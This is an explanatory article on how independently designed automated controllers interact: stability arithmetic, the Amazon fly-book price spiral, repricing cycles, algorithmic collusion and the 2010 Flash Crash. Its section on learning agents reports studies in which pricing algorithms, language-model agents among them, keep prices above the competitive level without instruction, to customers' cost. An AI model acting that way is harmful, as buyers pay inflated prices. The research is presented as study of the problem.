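# Runaway feedback between independently designed automated controllers

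## Controllers, feedback and independent design

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures something and acts to bring it toward a goal. Examples include a thermostat, the cruise control in a car, the bot that reprices goods in an online shop, the autoscaler that adds servers to a website when traffic rises, the algorithm that trades shares, and the inverter that feeds solar power into the grid. Engineers mostly design and test controllers one at a time, and most work well alone. But when several act on the same quantity, controllers that would each have held it steady alone can together make it swing back and forth, or push it further from its goal every round until something outside stops them. This is runaway feedback between independently designed controllers. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, can explain much of it with school arithmetic.

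### One loop

A household thermostat is a simple example of a controller. Someone sets a goal, say 20 degrees, and the thermostat measures the room's temperature, turning the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. The heating then changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next. A loop like this, in which a controller's action changes its later measurements, is called a feedback loop. Åström and Murray (2008) warn in their introductory textbook, *Feedback Systems*, that ordinary reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular in such a loop. The heater affects the temperature and the temperature affects the heater, so the two have to be analysed as a whole.

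Feedback is widely used because it copes with unexpected changes. The spinning governor on a steam engine closed the throttle when the engine sped up and opened it when the engine slowed, which kept the speed roughly constant whatever the load. But one textbook lists among the drawbacks of feedback that it can cause "oscillations or even runaway behavior". Even a thermostat has a mild form of this problem. Because heating plants and sensors lag, a good thermostat turns the heating off slightly before the room reaches its target temperature. Otherwise the temperature would swing too far and the heating would keep cycling on and off.

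### The smallest model

The deviation x is the difference between the quantity and its goal. Each round the controller measures x and removes a fraction k of it, leaving (1 − k)x. With k = 0.5, a deviation of 10 becomes 5, then 2.5, and approaches zero. With k = 1, it vanishes in one step. With k between 1 and 2, the controller overcorrects, so the deviation changes sign each round but still shrinks. For example, with k = 1.2, 10 becomes −2, then 0.4, then −0.08. At exactly 2 the deviation changes sign forever without changing size, and above 2 it changes sign and grows. A negative k pushes the quantity away from its goal, so the deviation grows without changing sign. The loop is therefore stable, meaning that it settles, only when k is between 0 and 2.

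If a second controller, built by somebody else and also with k = 1.2, acts on the same quantity, both measure the same deviation x in the same round and each removes 1.2x. This leaves x − 2.4x = −1.4x, which is larger in magnitude than the original deviation.

| Round | One controller, k = 1.2 | Two controllers, k = 1.2 each | One controller, k = 1.2, measurement one round old |
|---|---|---|---|
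| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 | −14 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.4 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 38.4 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −53.8 | 19.1 |

Neither design is faulty. A k of 1.2 is fairly high but well inside the limit, and the remaining distance to the limit is a simple kind of stability margin. Adding the second controller used up the first one's margin. The limit applies to the sum of the k's, so no fixed k is safe for every number of controllers. Two equal controllers each need a k below 1, and twenty each need a k below 0.1.

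The result depends on the timing of the corrections as well as their strength. If the second controller had measured the deviation only after the first had acted, the pair would have left −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04 of it, a smaller error than either leaves alone. The harm occurs because both controllers correct the same error in full and neither allows for the other's correction.

Delay has a similar harmful effect within a single loop. If the controller acts on a measurement one round old, the next deviation is the present one minus k times the previous one. A solution that multiplies by r every round must satisfy r² − r + k = 0. The two roots have product k, and when k exceeds 1/4 they are complex numbers of equal size, √k. Deviations therefore shrink only if k is below 1, whereas the limit without delay was 2. The controller with k = 1.2 was stable with fresh measurements, but with one round of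 delay it produces the swings in the last column of the table, which grow by about 10% a round on average.

Matsunaga (1999) gives the general rule in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, crediting it to Levin and May (1976) and to Kuruklis. With d rounds of delay, the limit on k is 2cos(dπ/(2d + 1)), which is 2 with no delay, 1 with one round, 0.62 with two, 0.45 with three and 0.15 with ten. The effects of delay and of adding controllers combine. Two controllers with k = 0.6 and measurements one round old would each settle alone, but together their k is 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so they do not settle.

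*Designing Controllable Computer Systems*, by Karamanolis, Karlsson and Zhu of Hewlett-Packard, describes a controller that divided a web service's capacity among groups of customers to keep response times on target. When it changed a group's share, requests already in the queue kept their old priority, so the change had no effect at first. The controller responded with larger changes, and response times began to oscillate. The researchers fixed this without changing the controller, by making the queue apply a new share at once to every waiting request. Measuring less often would not have been a general remedy, because the delay before a change took effect depended on how many requests were waiting and had no fixed upper bound.

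### Names for what goes wrong

An oscillation is a repeated swing of a quantity above and below its goal. It may die out, as it does for a single controller with k = 1.2.

A runaway is a deviation that grows each round until some outside limit stops it. The two controllers in the table produce a runaway that alternates in sign. With a negative k, the runaway goes steadily in one direction. Two shop bots can also produce a one-directional runaway when each sets its price from the other's.

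A limit cycle is an oscillation that neither dies out nor grows. In the bare model this happens only at exactly k = 2, but it is common in real controllers because they have limits on how hard they can push. Suppose each of the two controllers can move the quantity by at most 10 units a round. A small deviation still grows by a factor of 1.4 each round at first. Once it passes about 8.3, both controllers push as hard as they can, and the quantity then jumps back and forth by 20 units indefinitely. Every starting deviation ends in a swing of this width, except zero and exact multiples of 20, which the combined pushes of 20 units bring exactly to the goal. A runaway that meets a cap therefore often becomes a steady oscillation, and an operator who finds it may have no sign that it began as growth.

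Flapping is rapid switching between two states, such as in service and out of service. It is the form overcorrection takes when a controller has no intermediate setting. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a case from its October 2025 outage. AWS runs a program that checks the health of the machines that spread traffic among servers and withdraws any that fail. During the outage, the program was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Checks alternately failed and passed, so the program repeatedly took healthy machines out of service and put them back. This added to the program's workload and slowed it down. The delayed checks then triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic failover.

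### Treating the rest of the world as given

In independent design, the people who build a controller assume that nothing outside their own loop reacts to it. They allow for changes in prices, traffic or voltage, but not for changes caused by the controller. In the arithmetic above, each designer checked only that k = 1.2 is below 2.

This approximation is usually sensible. If the other controller on the same quantity has a k of 0.1, the pair leaves −0.3x instead of −0.2x, and nobody will notice. The approximation fails when the other controllers are about as strong and as fast as the one being designed, or when there are very many of them.

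Shared showers are an example of the second case. *Taking a shower in Youth Hostels* (Matzke and Challet, 2008) models a building whose hot water is too scarce for all its bathers, so each turn of one tap changes everyone's temperature. If the ideal is halfway between cold and hot and all the bathers turn their taps together, the temperature's sensitivity to the taps is a quarter of the number of bathers. That is 5 for twenty bathers, compared with 1 for a bather alone. In the one-line model, if each bather would correct half the error when alone, twenty together correct it two and a half times over, and the water goes from scalding to freezing. Matzke and Challet borrow the word "naive" for people who believe they face an external process that they don't contribute to, which is the independent-design assumption. Their results come only from simulations, in which bathers did better as they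 estimated the effect of their own taps more accurately. The improvement stopped about halfway to perfect knowledge, so a rough estimate was enough.

Secrecy is one reason firms that share infrastructure still design their controllers as if they were independent. Ford (2012) points out in *Icebergs in the Clouds* that cloud companies build on each other's services but have a competitive reason to hide their algorithms for allocating and optimising resources. Anyone trying to work out whether the combined system is stable would need those details. Ford's example, a load balancer and a power manager that would each be stable alone but could be unstable together, is deliberately simple, and he calls the paper speculative.

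Firms also test their controllers separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government of AI agents that deal with other organisations' agents, calls this the joint evaluation gap. No participant can examine the whole system, because it cannot inspect the other parties' agents. A firm can build stand-ins for them, for instance by running more copies of its own agent, but the test is only as good as the firm's guesses about how the others work. The study covers only agents built on language models, but the same gap exists for a pricing bot or an inverter.

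Ford notes that most of control theory's methods presuppose a "master system architect" who can control or at least describe every loop, and competing companies have no such person in common. Having a single owner only partly solves this problem. In *Managing Systems in an Age of Dynamic Complexity* (2019), Nolan, an engineer who runs large computer systems, writes that a single company now normally has several automatic controllers doing what its administrators once did by hand, and that working out all their possible interactions "is probably impossible" even when every controller is working correctly. She cites two Google outages as evidence. In one, in June 2019, the program that schedules data-centre maintenance shut down many copies of the program that controls the network, and service suffered for over three hours. The outage required two wrong settings and a software bug, so it supports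 her point about unforeseen interactions better than any claim about oscillation.

Runaway feedback need not be the fault of any particular device. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) uses the control theorists' term "closed-loop instability" for cases where a system and its controller are unstable in combination. With several independently designed controllers, the combination is larger and nobody has the complete design. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that competition favours agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, which leaves less time to intervene once the feedback starts to grow.

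### Four failures that look similar

Shared faults, retry storms, race conditions and collusion also involve many automated systems going wrong at once, but they work differently from runaway feedback and need different remedies.

When a fault sits in many copies of a program, or in one hidden supplier, everything that depends on it fails together without any of the parts reacting to each other. Ford gives the example of an application that keeps its data with two storage companies which, unknown to its owner, both rely on the same network provider. Overload collapse from retries is a feedback loop, but it runs through a single system's queue and not between controllers with their own goals. During the 2025 outage, the AWS program that manages physical servers took so long to renew its leases on them that the leases expired first, and every failure added another attempt to the queue. A race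 condition is an error in which the outcome depends on which program acts first. The same outage began with one, when a delayed program replaced a new address plan with an old one and a second program deleted the old one as out of date, leaving a major database service with no address. Collusion between pricing programs is nearly the opposite problem, because prices settle, but above the competitive level. Reid and colleagues observe that the firms running the programs typically gain from this at their customers' expense.

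## Pricing bots that raise each other's prices

### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54. Two shops also offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping. Both shops' prices went up the next day. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen tracked the prices until he worked out the pattern.

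Once a day a shop called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled every ln 2 / ln 1.268 ≈ 2.9 days. The prices Eisen recorded fit this closely. Bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57 on the second day, and eight more rounds raised it to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

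On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. The other shop followed with $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much, so its rule was still running. Climbing back to the peak from those prices would take ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln 1.268, or about 51 daily rounds. Nobody recorded the prices at which the original climb began. If they were similar, the climb began in late February, about seven weeks before the peak Eisen recorded.

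Each rule makes some sense on its own. Eisen presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook's rule is odder, because a shop that always charges more than its rival should sell nothing. Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not own the book. In that case it would have to buy a copy to fill an order, so it would add 27% to the rival's price and rely on its long record of good ratings to attract customers. Both shops treated the rival's price as independent information about the market, though that price was partly based on their own.

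A shop can normally tell from lost sales that its price is too high. But a shop does not expect to sell an out-of-print textbook every week, so weeks without an order looked normal, and nothing in the price record suggests that either rule took sales into account. Nobody checked the prices either, and Eisen noted that neither program had a built-in "sanity check". A simple maximum price would have been enough to stop the rise. Starting from $134.97, the book would have cost about $700 after one week and $3,800 after two, and nobody corrected it for another five weeks. According to the news agency UPI, Eisen thought that an Amazon worker had probably spotted the prices and fixed them by hand.

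### The product rule

If one seller charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first's, each round of repricing multiplies both prices by *ab*. This product is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a deviation. Prices keep rising if *ab* is above 1 and fall until they reach a floor if it is below 1. With more sellers in a ring, each basing its price on the next seller's, the loop gain is the product of all their multipliers. The small-gain theorem in control theory extends this rule to controllers that do more than multiply.

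Under this rule, any markup above about 0.17% by the other fly book seller would have made prices climb, because profnath undercut by only 0.17%. To stop prices climbing with the other seller's 27% markup, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%.

Some rules also add a fixed amount. Suppose one seller charges 98% of the other's price, and the other charges $3 more than the first. The gain is 0.98, and from any starting point the prices approach $147 and $150, closing 2% of the remaining distance each round. This loop is stable, but the final prices don't depend on the item's cost.

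When both sellers undercut, the price falls instead of rising as it did for the fly book. If profnath had faced a copy of itself, the gain would have been 0.9983 × 0.9983 = 0.9966, and the price would have halved about every 204 rounds. That is nearly seven months at one round a day, or 17 hours at one round every five minutes. Many repricing programs undercut by a cent or two instead of a percentage, which makes the price fall at a constant speed. Either way, the price stops just below the higher of the two sellers' minimum prices, because once that seller stops, the other needs to go only one step lower.

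A falling spiral therefore stops at a price chosen by someone who knows what the item cost, but a rising one stops only if someone has thought to set a ceiling. With a $200 ceiling, the fly book would have gone from $134.97 to $200 in two rounds and stayed there, with profnath's price at $199.66. Growth in one direction stops at a cap, whereas controllers that overcorrect keep swinging back and forth after they reach their limits.

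### Repricers on a real marketplace

Amazon sellers have a strong reason to watch each other's prices. When several shops offer the same item, one of them occupies the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase button, and about 82% of sales go through it. Chen, Mislove and Wilson found in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* that a low price relative to competitors was the best predictor of which shop occupied it.

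Chen and colleagues recorded the sellers and prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over four months in 2014 and 2015. They could not see the sellers' software, so they looked for sellers whose price closely tracked the lowest price, the second-lowest price or Amazon's own, and who had changed their price on a product at least 20 times. They found 543, which was 2.4% of all the sellers they saw but 38% of those who changed a price that often. Prices were much more volatile on products with these sellers, although volatile products may attract repricing software.

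Most of the suspected bots stayed close to the lowest price, but a number of sellers held theirs 15 to 30% above Amazon's, probably to cover Amazon's commission of about 15%. On one item, Amazon kept its price slightly above the cheapest of the other sellers. If two rules like these were the only ones pricing an item, the product of their multipliers would exceed 1 and both prices would keep rising. This rarely happens on a page with many sellers. A third seller with a fixed low price breaks the loop, because a bot that tracks the lowest price stops following the rising one. The fly book had only two new copies on offer, and the bots pricing them ignored the used ones.

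*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by the economist Leon Musolff, uses data from a repricing company to measure what happens when a shop turns on the software. Such shops cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%, an undercutting spiral that benefits buyers. The shops' cut was about 7% on the first day and was still deepening after a month.

Sellers dislike the fall in prices, so repricing companies offer "resetting" strategies, which raise the price at intervals in the hope that rivals will follow. According to The Sling, a competition policy commentary site, vendors openly advertise that they "avoid price wars". Resetting works where competition is thin. Musolff found that on products with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a shop adopted it. If this rise and the earlier fall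 applied to the same product, its market price would end up about where it began.

### Undercut, undercut, reset

A reset turns a falling price spiral into a cycle. Suppose two sellers' programs each undercut the other by a few cents. One stays at its floor price when it gets there, while the other jumps from its floor to its ceiling. The cheapest rival the first program finds is now at that ceiling, so it raises its own price to a few cents below. The two then undercut each other back down.

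Prices fall in an ordinary price war until a switch in one seller's program raises them again. This is a limit cycle, and its size depends on that seller's price floor and ceiling, not on the starting prices. The loop gain never exceeds 1.

Musolff works out which pairs of programs cycle if sellers choose their floors and ceilings in their own interest. Two pure undercutters end up pricing at cost, and so do two resetters. Prices cycle only when an undercutter faces a resetter. If profit then falls off equally on both sides of the monopoly price, the average price on the way down is exactly the monopoly price, which is what a single seller with no rivals would charge. Adding a second undercutter prevents this, because after the resetter raises its price, the two undercutters keep following each other at the bottom instead of joining it at the top.

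*Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Bramante, 2024) describes a test of these programs on a real marketplace. Bramante and three colleagues opened two seller accounts, stocked them with a cheap product and let pairs of repricers compete at prices between 2.00 and 2.65 for about a day and a half per contest. Prices usually changed every five or ten minutes, at about the same time on both accounts, so a program that undercut its rival was always undercutting an old price.

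The team's "relentless cycler" exploited that delay. It repeatedly cut its price by one cent more than the undercutter's step, without waiting for a response, and jumped back to the ceiling when it reached the floor. A full cycle took about two hours. The cycler held the advertised position around 86.5% of the time, compared with a theoretical maximum of 95.5%, mostly because updates did not always arrive on schedule. At one point an outside seller unexpectedly cut her price to 2.50. When the cycler then reset to 2.65, the undercutter went up only to 2.48, as expected when a third price interrupts the loop.

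A commercial repricer, sold as artificial intelligence, did worse, holding the advertised position less than half the time against the simple undercutter. EXP3, a standard learning algorithm that shifts towards whichever price moves have worked well, beat both. Bramante tested only one commercial product, which may have needed longer to learn. The researchers had told their programs to reset at the floor, so the experiment shows that the cycle works in practice but not how often sellers choose it.

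Musolff's data suggest that price cycles are relatively rare, even though at least one seller of every product in the sample used a repricing tool. His test misses many real cycles, however, because it requires at least seven downward steps between peaks and at least four cycles in a row. Bramante points out that an undercutter facing a bot that keeps cycling would do better to stay at its floor price than to follow the other bot's price up. Staying there would end the cycle, which may help explain why cycles are rare.

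### Spirals, collusion and coercion

Tacit collusion also raises prices without any agreement, but it works differently from a spiral. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) explains that each colluding firm gives up the quick profit from a price cut because it expects its rivals to retaliate with deeper cuts. If one firm does cut its price, the others punish it for a while, and prices can then return to their earlier level. A spiral has no such stable price, and its sellers don't punish each other's cuts. When profnath's price fell to $106.23, its rival multiplied that by 1.27, as it would have multiplied any other price. Colluding firms also profit from sales at the high price, whereas nobody is known to have bought the fly book at its inflated price.

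Like a spiral, a price cycle never settles, but it can be profitable. A seller who resets the cycle by raising its price accepts a brief loss of sales to bring a rival's price up.

Economists disagree about whether buyers have more to fear from collusion or from one firm using a superior algorithm without colluding. Most research has focused on collusion. MacKay and Weinstein argue that a single superior algorithm is in some respects the more serious threat, because a firm can adopt one on its own and the harm doesn't depend on the special market conditions that collusion requires.

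*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) describes how this could happen when one firm commits to a pricing rule that reacts faster than its rival can. The rule keeps the price high as long as the rival does the same, and undercuts the rival if it does not. A rival that cares only about this week's profit then keeps its price high, because a price cut would win few customers before the fast firm took them back. The firms are not colluding, since each is choosing what is most profitable for itself. The slow firm does not need to know about the algorithm. If it tries out prices and keeps those that earn more, the fast firm's reactions make the slow firm's customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Brown and MacKay find that in some cases buyers end up worse off than under full collusion.

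The evidence is mixed on whether one firm's algorithm is enough to raise prices. The best-known field study, by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, suggests it is not. According to Frick's summary in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had all adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one had. Brown and MacKay, however, cite a study that found unequal pricing speeds do raise prices, based on a petrol retailer that lost its ability to track rivals quickly after a legal settlement. Nobody has yet measured how common algorithmic coercion is. MacKay told WTOP, in *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive?* (2026), that his research had not looked at which companies do it.

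Competition law targets agreements, and coercion involves no agreement, so MacKay and Weinstein propose rules on how often firms may change prices or on whether their programs may use rivals' prices at all. Either rule would also have stopped or slowed the rise in the fly book's price.

### Agents that learn to price

The bots described so far mostly follow rules written by people. A learned controller gets its rule from training or trial and error. Economists have studied such agents mainly in simulation, and most of these agents settle into a stable pricing pattern.

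Much of this work uses Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. Two such programs can learn to hold prices above the competitive level, but they need about a million rounds. Frick replaced the table with neural networks, using a method called soft actor-critic, and pairs of programs reached high prices in about 50,000 rounds, which is still nearly six years if a round lasts an hour. In 36% of his tests, the programs had learned punishments that made a price cut unprofitable, which economists define as collusion. In the rest, a cut would typically have gained only hundredths of a percent.

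In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) found that two Q-learning sellers who take turns to move end in a mixture of fixed prices, cycles and collusive regimes. The average prices that most studies report conceal this variety. The outcome also depends on whether the agents ever stop experimenting. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning firms lock in a high price if it looks the most profitable when they stop experimenting. Agents that never stop may not settle at all. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) conjectures that they cycle in price competition too, but leaves the question open.

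Language models are newer to pricing. Fish and colleagues showed that they can reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In their market, two sellers offer an identical good and the cheaper seller gets every customer. As a baseline, they paired seven ordinary learning algorithms in all 28 combinations for ten million rounds, and 25 pairs ended with prices near cost.

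Language models selling in the same market ended up pricing near cost or far above it, depending on what information they saw and how they set prices. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and posted a new price every round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Models that saw only a summary of their own results, and chose a spread of prices to use for the next 25 rounds, drifted down towards cost. In further tests, in a market with less similar goods, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices far more than changing the form of the model's answer did, which suggests that the information was the main cause.

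Mixed pairs produced price cycles closest to those of ordinary repricers. A model that could see its rival's price held its own price high, and the other learned to sell just below it. Occasionally the first model dropped its price briefly to win some sales, or went back up to the ceiling. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". Unlike in the undercut-and-reset cycle, nobody programmed the reset.

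In one of their runs, prices spiraled upward. A language model competed against a simple rule that raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it by one step after none. From the third round, the model matched the rule's price exactly. A tie splits the customers, so the rule still made a sale and raised its price, and the model matched it again. Both reached the highest price allowed in round 21 and stayed there. This is a single run against a very naive opponent, and better-informed opponents brought prices down. Against one learning algorithm that could work out what every possible price would have earned, the model held a high price for about 200 rounds while its rival charged a step or two less and took most of the profit. The model then abandoned the high price, and both prices fell.

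Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, also find that high prices depend on which agents are competing. Two language-model agents told to maximise long-run profit settled 22% above the competitive price. Pairing one of them with a short-sighted agent cut this to 10%, and giving one agent less data than the other cut it to 7%. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Against a Q-learning program, the agents stayed near the competitive price. Shops with different software and different goals may therefore be less likely to overcharge buyers than the matched pairs in most experiments. However, a larger and a smaller version of the same model still settled 21% above the competitive price, about the same as a matched pair.

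None of these agents drove a price into the millions, but the simulations could hardly have shown it, because most of them confine prices to a fixed range. Unlike the programs that priced the fly book, the agents were also designed to seek profit, and a price that no customer will pay earns nothing.

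## Trading algorithms that read one another's trades as market signals

Each shop selling the fly book set its price based on one other seller's price. Trading programs often react to one another less directly, by tracking figures that depend on everyone's trades, including their own, such as the price or the number of contracts traded in the last minute. The best-documented case is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast.

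### A seller that followed volume

The US regulators of futures and shares, the CFTC and the SEC, published a joint report on the crash that autumn. According to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), prices had already been falling all day because of the European debt crisis. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., waiting orders to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

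At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The report did not name the company, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule is sensible in a normal market, where high volume usually means plenty of buyers and a 9% share keeps a large order from dominating. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company used human traders as well as programs that considered price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it took about 20 minutes.

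High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much, were probably among the first buyers, and they built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to get back towards their usual holdings, trading nearly 140,000 in the process. The fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

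With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Waiting buy orders had dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price stopped falling.

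### Sales that depend on volume, and volume that depends on sales

Let V(t) be the number of contracts traded in minute t and S(t) the number that the fund company sells. Its rule is

S(t) = 0.09 × V(t − 1).

Each sale also creates volume, because the buyer may pass the contract on. Suppose that each contract sold leads to m trades within the minute, counting the original sale, and that B contracts would have changed hands anyway. Then

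V(t) = B + m × S(t) = B + 0.09m × V(t − 1).

The loop gain is the product of the two sides' responses, 0.09m, just as it was the product of the two shops' multipliers. If nobody resells the contracts, m is 1 and the seller raises volume by only about 10%. If each contract changes hands five times, volume settles at 1.8B, and if each changes hands ten times, it settles at 10B. Above about 11 trades per contract, the gain exceeds 1 and volume no longer settles. At 12 trades per contract, volume and sales grow by 8% a minute, doubling every nine minutes until the order is complete.

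A seller who waits for a better price sells less as the price falls, which counteracts the fall. The seller's rule lacks this effect because it does not include price. If B rises because other traders are nervous, the rule also increases sales in the same proportion, even when m is small.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post that appeared with the report, attributes the crash to this loop. The loop certainly existed, since the report describes the program speeding up, but its strength is unknown. Calculating m would require knowing which trades the seller caused, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts cannot see the specifications of the programs active that day. The gain may have been well below 1, with most of the extra volume coming from the rest of the market.

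### How much one seller mattered

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied to the report at once. It calculated that the fund company accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that the company sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. The second figure agrees with the regulators' own, which show that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The first is compatible with the program's target of 9% of the previous minute's volume, which is a smaller share of the current minute's volume when volume is rising.

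The seller's share of total volume is a poor measure of its effect, however, because much of that volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly. Net sales are a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the fund company's 35,000, the sellers would have sold roughly 45,000, less than the buyers bought. This calculation is rough, because the buyers might have bought less had the price not fallen, but it suggests that the order was large enough to matter. Its pace was also high enough to matter, averaging 2,700 contracts a minute, compared with fewer than 250 in the earlier sale.

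High-frequency traders have also received much of the blame. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), which has the same title as Aldrich's paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of which account made each E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They sorted the 15,422 accounts active on 6 May by behaviour and found 16 high-frequency traders and 179 slower market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell.

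They then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. On the earlier days, the high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose one step than when it stayed still. The market makers bought about 14 fewer. Trading in the direction of the price pushes it further, so the high-frequency traders could add to a fall that had already started. But they traded much the same way during the crash as before it. Their combined holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000.

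Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. So the programs, following the same rules as before, behaved very differently as a group once the order arrived in a thin market.

Aldrich and colleagues analysed every E-mini message, covering orders as well as trades, to the millisecond. They were testing the US government's allegation that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he never meant to fill. Sarao's alleged orders were far from the current price, and they found that order imbalances that far away had almost no relation to later price changes. They consider the regulators' explanation, a large sell order executed disruptively in an unsettled market, sufficient to account for the data.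 Their simulation shows that this mechanism can work, although they acknowledge that others could too.

Later work looks at the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that follows the same index, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes his research with Menkveld. They found that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the widest gap, sellers offered the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers bid for SPY. The fund company could then sell only to buyers in its own market, which Menkveld and Yueshen estimate cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6% of the order. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes the evidence for this cause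 as "suggestive". Their explanation adds to the regulators' account more than it contradicts it, because a seller cut off from other markets moves the price further with each contract.

### Five seconds without trades

The five-second pause affected the buyers more than the seller. The seller's program went on selling afterward until about 2:51, as the market rose, and its signal barely changed because it measured volume over a full minute. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting, and the fund company alone would have used them up in under half a minute at its average pace. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but could not trade, so buy orders could accumulate without being filled immediately. The high-frequency traders also had to stop trading contracts among themselves. Over the next 23 minutes the price rose 6.4%, more than reversing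 the 5.1% fall.

Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of such pauses, followed by an auction in which trading restarts at a single price. Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that public reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the data feed began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started immediately. Traders who had withdrawn because the data looked wrong may have come back once the labels explained the problem. They called this idea preliminary, and the effects of the pause and the labels cannot be separated using a single crash in which they came so close together.

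The sudden fall also triggered many firms' automatic trading pauses at about the same time, even though their thresholds differed. Some firms that normally stood ready to buy shares left the market entirely. A market-wide pause gives buyers time to return, but these separate pauses removed buyers while trading continued. Orders to sell at any price then reached "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that nobody expected to use. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their values minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

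Regulators first responded with a rule that stopped trading in a share across the country for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Such a pause begins only after somebody has traded at the bad price, so rules that took effect in 2013 added price bands, known as limit up-limit down. These bands block trades outside a range around the share's average price over the last five minutes. For the largest shares, the range was 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stayed at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading paused for five minutes.

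Because the band moves with the average, it limits how fast a price can fall more than how far. In a steady decline, the five-minute average lags the price by about two and a half minutes, so a share can fall by almost 2% a minute without touching a 5% band. Market-wide halts limit how far prices can fall. Under the 2013 rules, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it was nearly the end of the day. A fall of 20% ended trading for the day. The halts in force in 2010 did not trigger on 6 May, although the main indices fell 9 to 10% below the previous close, enough to cross the later 7% threshold.

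### Forced sales that force more sales

Price, like volume, can be the signal in such a loop. Crypto exchanges let customers bet on the price of a currency with much more money than they put in. If someone puts in $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position, a 10% fall wipes out the stake. The exchange's program therefore closes the position before the losses exceed the stake, which is called liquidation. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges rely on this to stay solvent. But closing the position means selling, which lowers the price and may trigger the next customer's liquidation.

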